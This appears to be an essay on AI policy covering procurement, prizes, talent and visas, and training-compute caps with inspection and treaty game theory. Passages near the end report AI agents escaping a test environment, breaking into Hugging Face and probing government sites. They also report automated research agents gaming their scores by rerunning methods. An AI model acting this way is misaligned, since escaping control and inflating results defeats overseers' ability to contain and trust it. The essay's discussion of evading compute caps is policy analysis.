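EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not to Steer* accepts that public money helped create the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but distinguishes this from trying to control AI's effect on jobs. Officials who review grants choose a scientific problem and don't usually try to predict how an invention will change the demand for labor, which would take much more foresight.

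Governments can also create a market for a technology by buying it. Chinese local governments wanted facial recognition for surveillance, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that they steered the country's AI start-ups toward it by buying so much of it. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) that the companies whose police contracts gave them more camera data later released more commercial software. The contracts changed what these companies could sell to other customers, so the effect outlasted the purchase.

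The US federal government spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, according to the AI Now Institute. It has much more influence through health care, where public insurance programs pay about $2.1 trillion a year. A thousandth of that is close to the planned six-year budget of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Changing what these programs reimburse could create a large market for AI that helps nurses treat more patients, without a new research budget.

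An earlier federal program shows that public spending can get a technology widely adopted without ensuring that it works well. From 2009, the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and it later penalized those that didn't. About 10 percent of hospitals had them at the start, and nearly all did within a decade. But many doctors complained that the software served billing better than patient care.

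### Paying only for results

Prizes and purchase commitments put more of the risk on the developer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of those, and also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems publicly, so both software maintainers and attackers can use them.

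A prize rewards the invention but doesn't guarantee that anyone will produce it in quantity. An advance purchase commitment addresses this with a promise to pay a set price for each unit, up to a limit. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to test the idea with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and kills many young children in poor countries.

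The program aimed for 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 30 million a year for ten years, or 15 percent of the target, earned $225 million, which was 15 percent of the fund. It received $7 a dose until its share ran out, after about 64 million doses, and had to sell the rest for no more than $3.50. The high early price helped pay for a factory, and the cap stopped the company from raising its price once countries depended on it.

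GSK and Pfizer signed up to the advance market commitment in 2010. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries caught up with the global vaccination rate about five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

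This result is encouraging, but the program tested only part of the idea. Pfizer already sold an earlier version of its vaccine in rich countries, and both companies' new versions were far along in development. The commitment mainly paid them to build more capacity. It's less clear whether a commitment could start research on a product that doesn't exist yet. Doctors Without Borders objected that the money subsidized two large companies, much as AI Now objects to cloud contracts. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India arrived only about ten years after the program began.

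Britain is trying something similar for AI hardware. In November 2025, its government promised up to £100 million to buy chips from British start-ups if the chips meet a required standard. This should work reasonably well because a chip's speed and power use are easy to measure. However, it may support companies in Britain without changing what AI is used for.

Safety is much harder to buy this way. A regulator can test a vaccine and count the doses, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an advanced AI model will behave well in every situation. A developer paid to pass a test would train its model to pass that test. Purchase commitments work better for products whose results can be checked, such as repaired software or a tutoring program that raises children's scores in a randomized trial.

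### When a small sum can matter

Public money has the most effect where companies have little reason to spend their own. The Protein Data Bank, a free collection of protein structures that depends on public funding, began in 1971 with seven entries. Scientists spent decades adding to it, starting long before anyone planned to build the kind of narrow, useful AI it made possible. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 of its structures. No company would have paid for so much work and then given the results to its competitors.

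A government could do the same for other neglected uses by collecting data on rare diseases, or by building good tests of whether an AI system deceives its users. Developers could then work on those problems cheaply, and the data would remain useful after the grants ended. General models would learn from the same data, so this approach would work better for increasing medical research than for reducing the number of AI agents.

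Small sums have much less effect when they fund work that competes directly with what the hyperscalers sell. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a subsidy too small to change which research pays best may not change what anyone works on. A few hundred million dollars might double the number of people working on a neglected safety problem, but it won't persuade a frontier developer to give up general agents that bring in billions.

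## Can talent be moved toward chosen work?

A government that doubles the budget for a neglected problem also needs people to work on it. It has to attract researchers from other jobs, train new ones or bring them in from abroad. Data center construction has the same constraint, because the electricians it needs may already be busy on another site.

### Where researchers and electricians work

The best recent count is Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It tracks 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of the total, from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The percentages below come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The headcounts are those percentages multiplied by the sample sizes in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

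| Where they work | Share, 2022 | Share, 2025 | People, 2022 | People, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% | about 850 | about 4,170 |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% | about 1,460 | about 3,520 |

The American share fell even though the number of tracked researchers in the United States more than doubled, because China's number grew almost fivefold. Both increases partly reflect a bigger conference and sample. The count also leaves out authors without detailed online profiles, and it poorly represents frontier developers, which keep much of their best work unpublished.

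Of the researchers working in China, 97 percent earned their first degree there, compared with 34 percent of those working in the United States. Visa policy therefore matters far more to American AI research than to Chinese research. Europe is losing ground as an employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top of the ranking, which Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead.

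Pay for AI and construction work varies widely. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024, with median annual pay of $62,350, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The head of Skillit, a construction recruiting firm, told The Wall Street Journal that workers who move to data center projects often earn 25 to 30 percent more.

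AI researchers, unlike the electricians who build data centers, can work on another continent from the data center they use, but they need access to one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for few subordinates and as many chips as possible. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) found that nearly 70 percent of new American AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. By 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as universities'. Researchers who study very large models can't do much of that work at a university, so a government that offers them a good salary but no compute will struggle to hire them.

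### Why extra money mostly raises pay

If the number of researchers barely responds to pay, most of an increase in research spending goes to higher salaries. The elasticity of supply, e, measures this response. A 1 percent rise in pay increases the number of researchers by about e percent, so headcount is proportional to pay raised to the power e.

Spending on researchers equals headcount times pay, so it is proportional to pay raised to the power 1 + e. Pay therefore grows as spending to the power 1/(1 + e), and headcount grows as spending to the power e/(1 + e).

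Suppose the elasticity e is 0.5 and spending rises by 30 percent. Headcount grows by a factor of 1.3 to the power 1/3, or about 9 percent, and pay grows by a factor of 1.3 to the power 2/3, or about 19 percent. If e were 2, headcount would grow by about 19 percent and pay by about 9 percent. The elasticity is usually lower at first because training is slow. A doctorate takes about five years, and an electrician's apprenticeship four or five.

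Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in American wage data. Federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies without federal money also had to pay scientists more, so public spending displaced some private research.

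His figures may not carry over to AI, because salaries made up most of the research spending he studied, while AI developers also spend heavily on compute. Displacing private research is a drawback if the government wants more research overall, but it is the aim if the government wants people to leave that research for other work.

Supply to a single field is also more elastic than supply to the whole profession, because people can switch from nearby fields. If 1,000 people worked on AI safety and 50,000 on other AI research, only 2 percent of the other researchers would have to switch to double the number working on safety. A modest raise might be enough to attract them, provided the people who switch are suited to the work.

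A government can also increase the supply of scientists directly. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticized American policy for subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them. He proposed fellowships that graduate students could take to any university. Such fellowships would do little for AI in the next two years but could matter a lot in ten.

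### American visas

Immigration is the fastest way to add trained people. American companies mostly hire foreign graduates on H-1B visas, which the government limits to 85,000 new visas a year, though universities are exempt. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which had previously cost about $2,000 to $5,000. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* explains that the fee mainly affected people hired from abroad. Foreign students already in the United States could often change their status without triggering it.

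Spread over a three-year first visa, the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. That is trivial for a company competing for a famous researcher, but it adds nearly half to the cost of a university postdoc who earns $70,000. The fee therefore favors rich companies over universities and start-ups.

The fee isn't in force for now. A federal judge in Boston ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, according to Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers*. On September 30, a judge in California blocked it because the agencies had skipped the required public comment. The administration has appealed both rulings. The US Chamber of Commerce lost a third case and appealed. As of early November, the courts hadn't settled whether the president has the authority to impose such a fee, according to Mint's *US midterm election 2026 results*.

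The administration is also trying to introduce a permanent fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking. Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* reports that the new fee would apply only to petitions that count toward the annual limit, which would spare universities. In October 2026 the Labor Department suspended eight companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, from a program that most employers must use to sponsor a worker for permanent residence.

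Students have faced similar uncertainty. In November, one federal judge struck down a rule that would have limited most foreign students to four years at a time, and another suspended new limits on their internships, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Such rules may deter a student choosing where to start a five-year doctorate, even if the courts eventually overturn them.

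### What visa limits do to hiring

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) combined visa records with data on American multinationals. For every H-1B rejection, the average company hired 0.4 people abroad, mostly in China, India and Canada, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Jobs in research and development moved the most. After the United States lowered the annual H-1B limit in 2004, companies that depended on these visas increased their foreign employment 27 percent more than other companies, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

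If the same pattern holds in AI, a hundred visa rejections at a company like Google would create about 90 jobs in cities such as Toronto or Bangalore. Researchers hired there could still train models on chips in Texas, so a visa limit would change where they live more than what they work on. Small companies have no foreign offices where they could hire instead, and Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants.

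Construction work is harder to move. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona chip factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers to install its equipment. It planned to bring in technicians from Taiwan. A visa for one such technician could speed up the buildout more than a visa for another researcher.

### Recruitment in Europe and China

In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million over three years to attract scientists in every field. Meta reportedly offered Deitke alone nearly half that amount. Europe can't match such pay, but it may attract scientists who have lost American grants or worry about their visas.

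China has recruited scientists from abroad for much longer. Its Young Thousand Talents program offered researchers under 40 money and laboratory space to move to China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) found in *Science* that it attracted very good scientists, though the best tended to stay abroad. Those who returned went on to publish more papers as lead scientist than similar researchers who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams.

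Retention probably explains more of China's recent rise than recruitment does. In the Carnegie sample, 69 percent of researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in China in the latest period, up from 57 percent in 2022. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Ma attributes this to the growth of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and to American entry barriers, and says Chinese pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* also credits research funding and help with housing. Nobody has separated the effect of these policies from that of having good employers at home.

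India, which has few such employers, retained only 10 percent of the 411 researchers in the sample who took their first degree there.

### Public salaries and safety fellowships

Governments need their own researchers to test models and write rules. The ordinary American pay scale capped federal salaries at $195,200 in 2025. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which would hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Those salaries are competitive for a young programmer but far below what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher.

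Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that pay is not the only way to attract talent. It offers technical staff up to about £145,000, yet it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as its chief scientist. The institute can also offer access to unreleased models and influence over government policy. A public body without either would find it harder to recruit such people.

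Fellowships reach people earlier in their careers. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced AI safety mentors, says that about 80 percent of its earlier participants now work in the field. Many of them would have ended up there anyway, since they had applied to a safety program. A better test of the program's effect would compare participants with applicants it narrowly rejected. Fellows also need compute, and the Anthropic Fellows Program has offered roughly as much money for it as for living costs.

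### Non-competes and team purchases

A non-compete clause forbids employees from joining a competitor for a time after they leave. California has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, which made it easier for a group of OpenAI researchers to leave and found Anthropic in 2021. Google DeepMind, based in London, has reportedly kept some departing staff on paid leave for up to a year.

Michigan provides the best evidence on what these clauses do. In 1985 it began to enforce them, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often, compared with inventors in states that still didn't enforce the clauses. In a later study, Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that inventors also became more likely to leave Michigan for those states.

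The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on noncompete agreements in 2024, but a Texas judge struck it down, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. A ban would let researchers leave for work they think is more important, but it wouldn't determine what that work is. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with strong views on safety, and they created another competitor in the race to build better models.

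A company that can't stop competitors from hiring its employees one at a time may also lose a whole team. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Such deals tend to move talent toward companies that already have the most compute.

### Limits on working for a rival country

A government can also try to keep skilled workers from taking their knowledge abroad. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. ASML immediately told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and some American engineers left their jobs at Chinese chip companies.

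The United States refuses visas to some Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that work with China's military. InfoCom reports that China has adopted rules that let it stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they violate export controls and threaten national technological security.

These limits can drive away people a country wants to keep. According to VnEconomy, about 35 percent of researchers at American AI institutions are Chinese. After federal investigations into researchers' links with China, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, but the United States would lose far more from a large departure than from a few leaks. A rule that covers specific work, such as the one on chip production, is less likely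 to drive people away than suspicion of a whole nationality.

### Researchers as a political force

Good researchers are hard to replace, so they can influence what their employers do. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Some of the directors who dismissed him were among the company's strongest advocates of caution, so staff pressure doesn't always favor safety.

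On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A copy of the signatory list made on July 28 by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement had more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are*.

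The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the statement was not a protest against management. No signatory threatened to resign or refuse work, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many didn't want a pause. The statement's main effect may be to make it harder for companies to tell lawmakers that only outsiders worry about the pace.

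Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees took a more direct risk earlier in the year by urging their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. The Pentagon had already penalized Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on* says both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

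Governments can make it safer for AI companies' staff to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. The company dropped the practice after it became public. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks at large developers. Such laws cost little and give regulators information that an outside inspector might take months to find.

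### Can AI replace the researchers?

Governments will have less reason to compete for researchers if AI can do the same work. Working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI can do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and picked small open models that showed them. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared its score with the others. A separate program scored the models on tests whose questions the copies never saw.

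The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't been told about. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each human earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person earned in an eight-hour day, though this excludes the cost of the chips used to train and test the models.

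The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20 percent for the human proposals. But Anthropic notes that Claude's best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human one. The winning methods may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. The models did worse in all ten cases, although the declines were within the margin of error.

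The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The study reported no methods from those attempts. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which a more capable system might not do.

The study's larger limitation is that every problem came with a way to measure success. Human researchers still have to find failures that nobody has a test for, and some may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. Chen and colleagues warn that safety research could therefore improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

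Automation eases the wage problem for work that can be measured, because a company can run twice as many agents without raising anyone's pay. Extra spending then buys more research until chips run short, after which it raises the price of compute instead of salaries. Fellowships and visas would then matter most for the people who decide what to measure, and a government that wanted more safety research would have to secure compute for it. Employees would also lose bargaining power, because resignations would do less harm to a company that can replace much of their work with its own chips.

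## Can caps on training runs hold?

A government worried about the most capable AI systems could limit their training directly. The construction halt that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez want would stop every new data center. A cap on training would let ordinary computing continue and directly affect only the few companies that train the largest models. But it would be harder to enforce than a construction halt, because a forbidden training run looks from outside like any other work on the same chips.

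Most proposals measure a training run by its total compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). If each of the roughly 400,000 chips at the finished Abilene site performs a quadrillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

### Reports, licenses, caps and halts

The mildest rule requires developers to tell a regulator about large runs, which shows officials who is training what but doesn't stop anyone from training. The FRONTIER Act would put reporting duties on developers that exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP.

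Under a licensing system, a developer needs approval before training or releasing a model. Anthony Aguirre proposes one in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. Its requirements depend on how many of three properties a system has: high capability, broad abilities and the ability to act alone. A system with two of them would need registration before training and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. A system with all three would need a government's approval before training began. Under licensing, a regulator can consider a project's actual risks, but approval before training requires it to understand a model that doesn't exist yet.

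A fixed cap bans training runs above a certain size. Officials can apply it without evaluating the model, but size is a rough guide to danger. An efficient run under the cap can produce a more capable model than a wasteful run over it.

A rule can instead halt development when a model fails a safety test. This targets the danger more directly, but the test may come too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. He therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

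### Two proposals a thousandfold apart

Aguirre sets out his caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same book. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization where Barnett also works, have drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until developers can do it safely, which they think could take decades.

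| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight of smaller runs | Registration above 10^25 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Limit on running a model | 10^20 FLOP per second | None for existing models |
| Control of chips | Remote permission for large clusters | Monitored sites for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
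| Research | No general restriction | Ban on work that advances toward superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Who decides | National regulators, then an international agency | A council led by the United States and China |

Aguirre's cap exceeded the compute used to train any model that existed when he proposed it in 2025. The MIRI cap is lower than the roughly 4×10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its R1 model. On the same assumptions as before, the full Abilene site could reach Aguirre's cap in about four weeks and MIRI's in about 40 minutes.

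Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop any run above the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. It would then require chipmakers to build in controls, so that a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would later take over. Developers of the riskiest systems would also be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence.

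Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries outside the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more.

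### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap allows nine times as much effective compute after two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it allows 36 times as much. Barnett cites estimates of the annual efficiency gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

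| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute under the same cap after two years | Time until a 10^24 run matches a 10^27 run today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.7 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the strict MIRI cap would therefore allow in less than seven years what Aguirre's cap allows today. A cap might slow progress, because developers learn a lot from their largest runs, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute.

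Regulators could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1×10^26 after two years to allow no more capable models than it does today. The international agency he proposes would have the power to lower it, though he accepts that caps will become harder to maintain. Each reduction would subject more companies to the cap and give them a reason to lobby against the next one.

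A lower cap also requires inspectors to watch smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need almost five years to complete a 10^24 run. After two years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, they could train an equally capable model in under seven months. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually be enough.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute. They note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is about two years' normal progress at once. A similar discovery could undermine an agreement with little warning. They think these research restrictions would be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

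Those methods would work poorly against a classified government program, and they would matter less if AI could do the research itself. A broad ban could also block work that makes AI cheaper for hospitals or easier to inspect. But Aguirre's plan leaves developers free to find techniques that would make its cap obsolete.

### Running models harder, or training them in pieces

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference, the running of a finished model. The paper lists three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing model.

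Aguirre would count all the computation behind a model's output. If a model was fine-tuned from another model or trained on its answers, the total would include the other model's computation. This would be difficult to account for, because a developer could train on a competitor's answers without admitting it or knowing how much compute the competitor had used. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, would restrict heavy inference.

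Barnett replies that if dangerous uses of inference need a large cluster, inspectors will already be watching it. This argument fails if a few chips are enough, which efficiency gains make more likely every year.

Developers could also get around a cap by splitting a run among many sites. A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that many small sites, each below the proposed monitoring limit, could together exceed 10^24 FLOP, though at a higher cost than one large site. For example, 100 clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. They could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 18 days if the slow links between them caused no delay, or in about two months at a third of that speed.

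Barnett suggests limiting the memory or number of chips in unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled developer might disguise them. These measures would affect many more people than a cap on a few giant sites, and ordinary businesses would reasonably object.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors at a declared data center could start by counting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests matching each chip's unique identifier to a register, then comparing the site's electricity use with what those chips should need.

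If a country declares 10,000 Blackwell chips, they should draw about 20 megawatts, at Abilene's rate of about two kilowatts each. A reading of 23 megawatts could mean 1,500 undeclared chips or inefficient servers. The owner could also hide chips from the meter by powering them with a secret cable or generator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends inspections and cross-checks against cooling equipment and heat emissions. Meters on individual chips would be more precise, but might require altering thousands of servers.

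The cap determines how precise inspections must be. A 5 percent error at this site could hide 500 chips. Those chips would take more than 60 years to reach Aguirre's limit but only about 23 days to reach MIRI's. A low cap gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but cheating on it is much harder to catch.

Chip counts and power readings don't show what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the owner's account. Governments may not want to share such records from a military site. Barnett suggests that if they can't agree on anything better, they switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. The owners would lose the income from serving customers.

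Aguirre is optimistic about controls inside the chips. Phones already have secure hardware that blocks unapproved software, and he thinks current AI chips have what a first version would need. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on compute meters, proofs of compliance and remote enforcement that don't yet exist at the standard governments would need. The controls would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart, whereas a phone's lock mostly has to stop a thief.

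Finding undeclared sites is probably the hardest part of enforcing a cap. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it a critical challenge for any agreement. Location checks won't find a chip that its owner has disconnected. A hidden site with 1% of the smuggled computing power that Epoch AI estimates is in China could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in less than five days. Tracking new chips should be easier, because few factories make them.

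### When rivals would both hold back

Whether a country wants an agreement depends on how it weighs the danger of the technology against the danger of losing to a rival, much as in the race between firms. Even perfect inspections wouldn't make it want one.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A country that races alone gains 10 points of power and its rival loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains. The risk of a disaster that hurts both equally is zero if both hold back, 10 percent if one races and 15 percent if both do. The table shows one country's average result under three assumptions about how bad the disaster would be.

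| This country | Its rival | Disaster costs 40 | Disaster costs 160 | Disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 6 | −6 | −30 |
| Holds back | Races | −14 | −26 | −50 |
| Races | Races | −6 | −24 | −60 |

If the disaster lowers payoffs by 40, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up with −6, although both would prefer 0. An agreement can hold only if each expects to catch the other cheating and respond in time.

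When the harm from a disaster is set at 160, both countries fear the technology more than they fear each other. A country that races alone now expects to lose 16 from disaster and gain only 10 in power, so it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. But it still races if it thinks the rival is racing. Inspections matter here because they let each side see that the other is holding back. When the harm is set at 400, a country holds back even if its rival races.

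Both governments need to fear the disaster enough to hold back. If one would lose 160 in a disaster and the other 40, then without an enforceable agreement the second will race, and the first will then race too.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long such an agreement could last. In its model, racing by both countries remains a stable outcome, and cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. In an illustrative example, one country is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

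During a pause, both countries keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. After two years, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. Gan calculates that the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, so their agreement would need to last 60 months.

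The exact dates depend on Gan's assumptions, and he leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect sensitive sites. But the model gives a good reason to combine a training cap with limits on new chips or data centers, because each side would have longer to respond if compute grew more slowly during a pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader would also catch up faster, in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip controls on China could therefore make an agreement easier to police, though they also make Beijing less willing to sign one.

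### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Companies have tried pausing training voluntarily. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after further incidents and said it would resume only with additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

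These pauses show that a developer can stop a run when it has a reason to. But the developer also decides when to restart, and it faces the same pressure from competitors as a country does from a rival. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

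Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed July's open letter asking Washington to help develop ways to slow AI. He later proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Industry coordination may need an exemption from competition law.

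On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor may help the public learn about problems but can't stop a company from training a larger model.

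Trump has refused to slow the industry. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to be careful." In the same article, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

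### The talks with China

On September 24, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the two governments' first AI dialogue, which had just taken place. The governments then agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical terms from Beijing, which calls the talks an "AI Dialogue."

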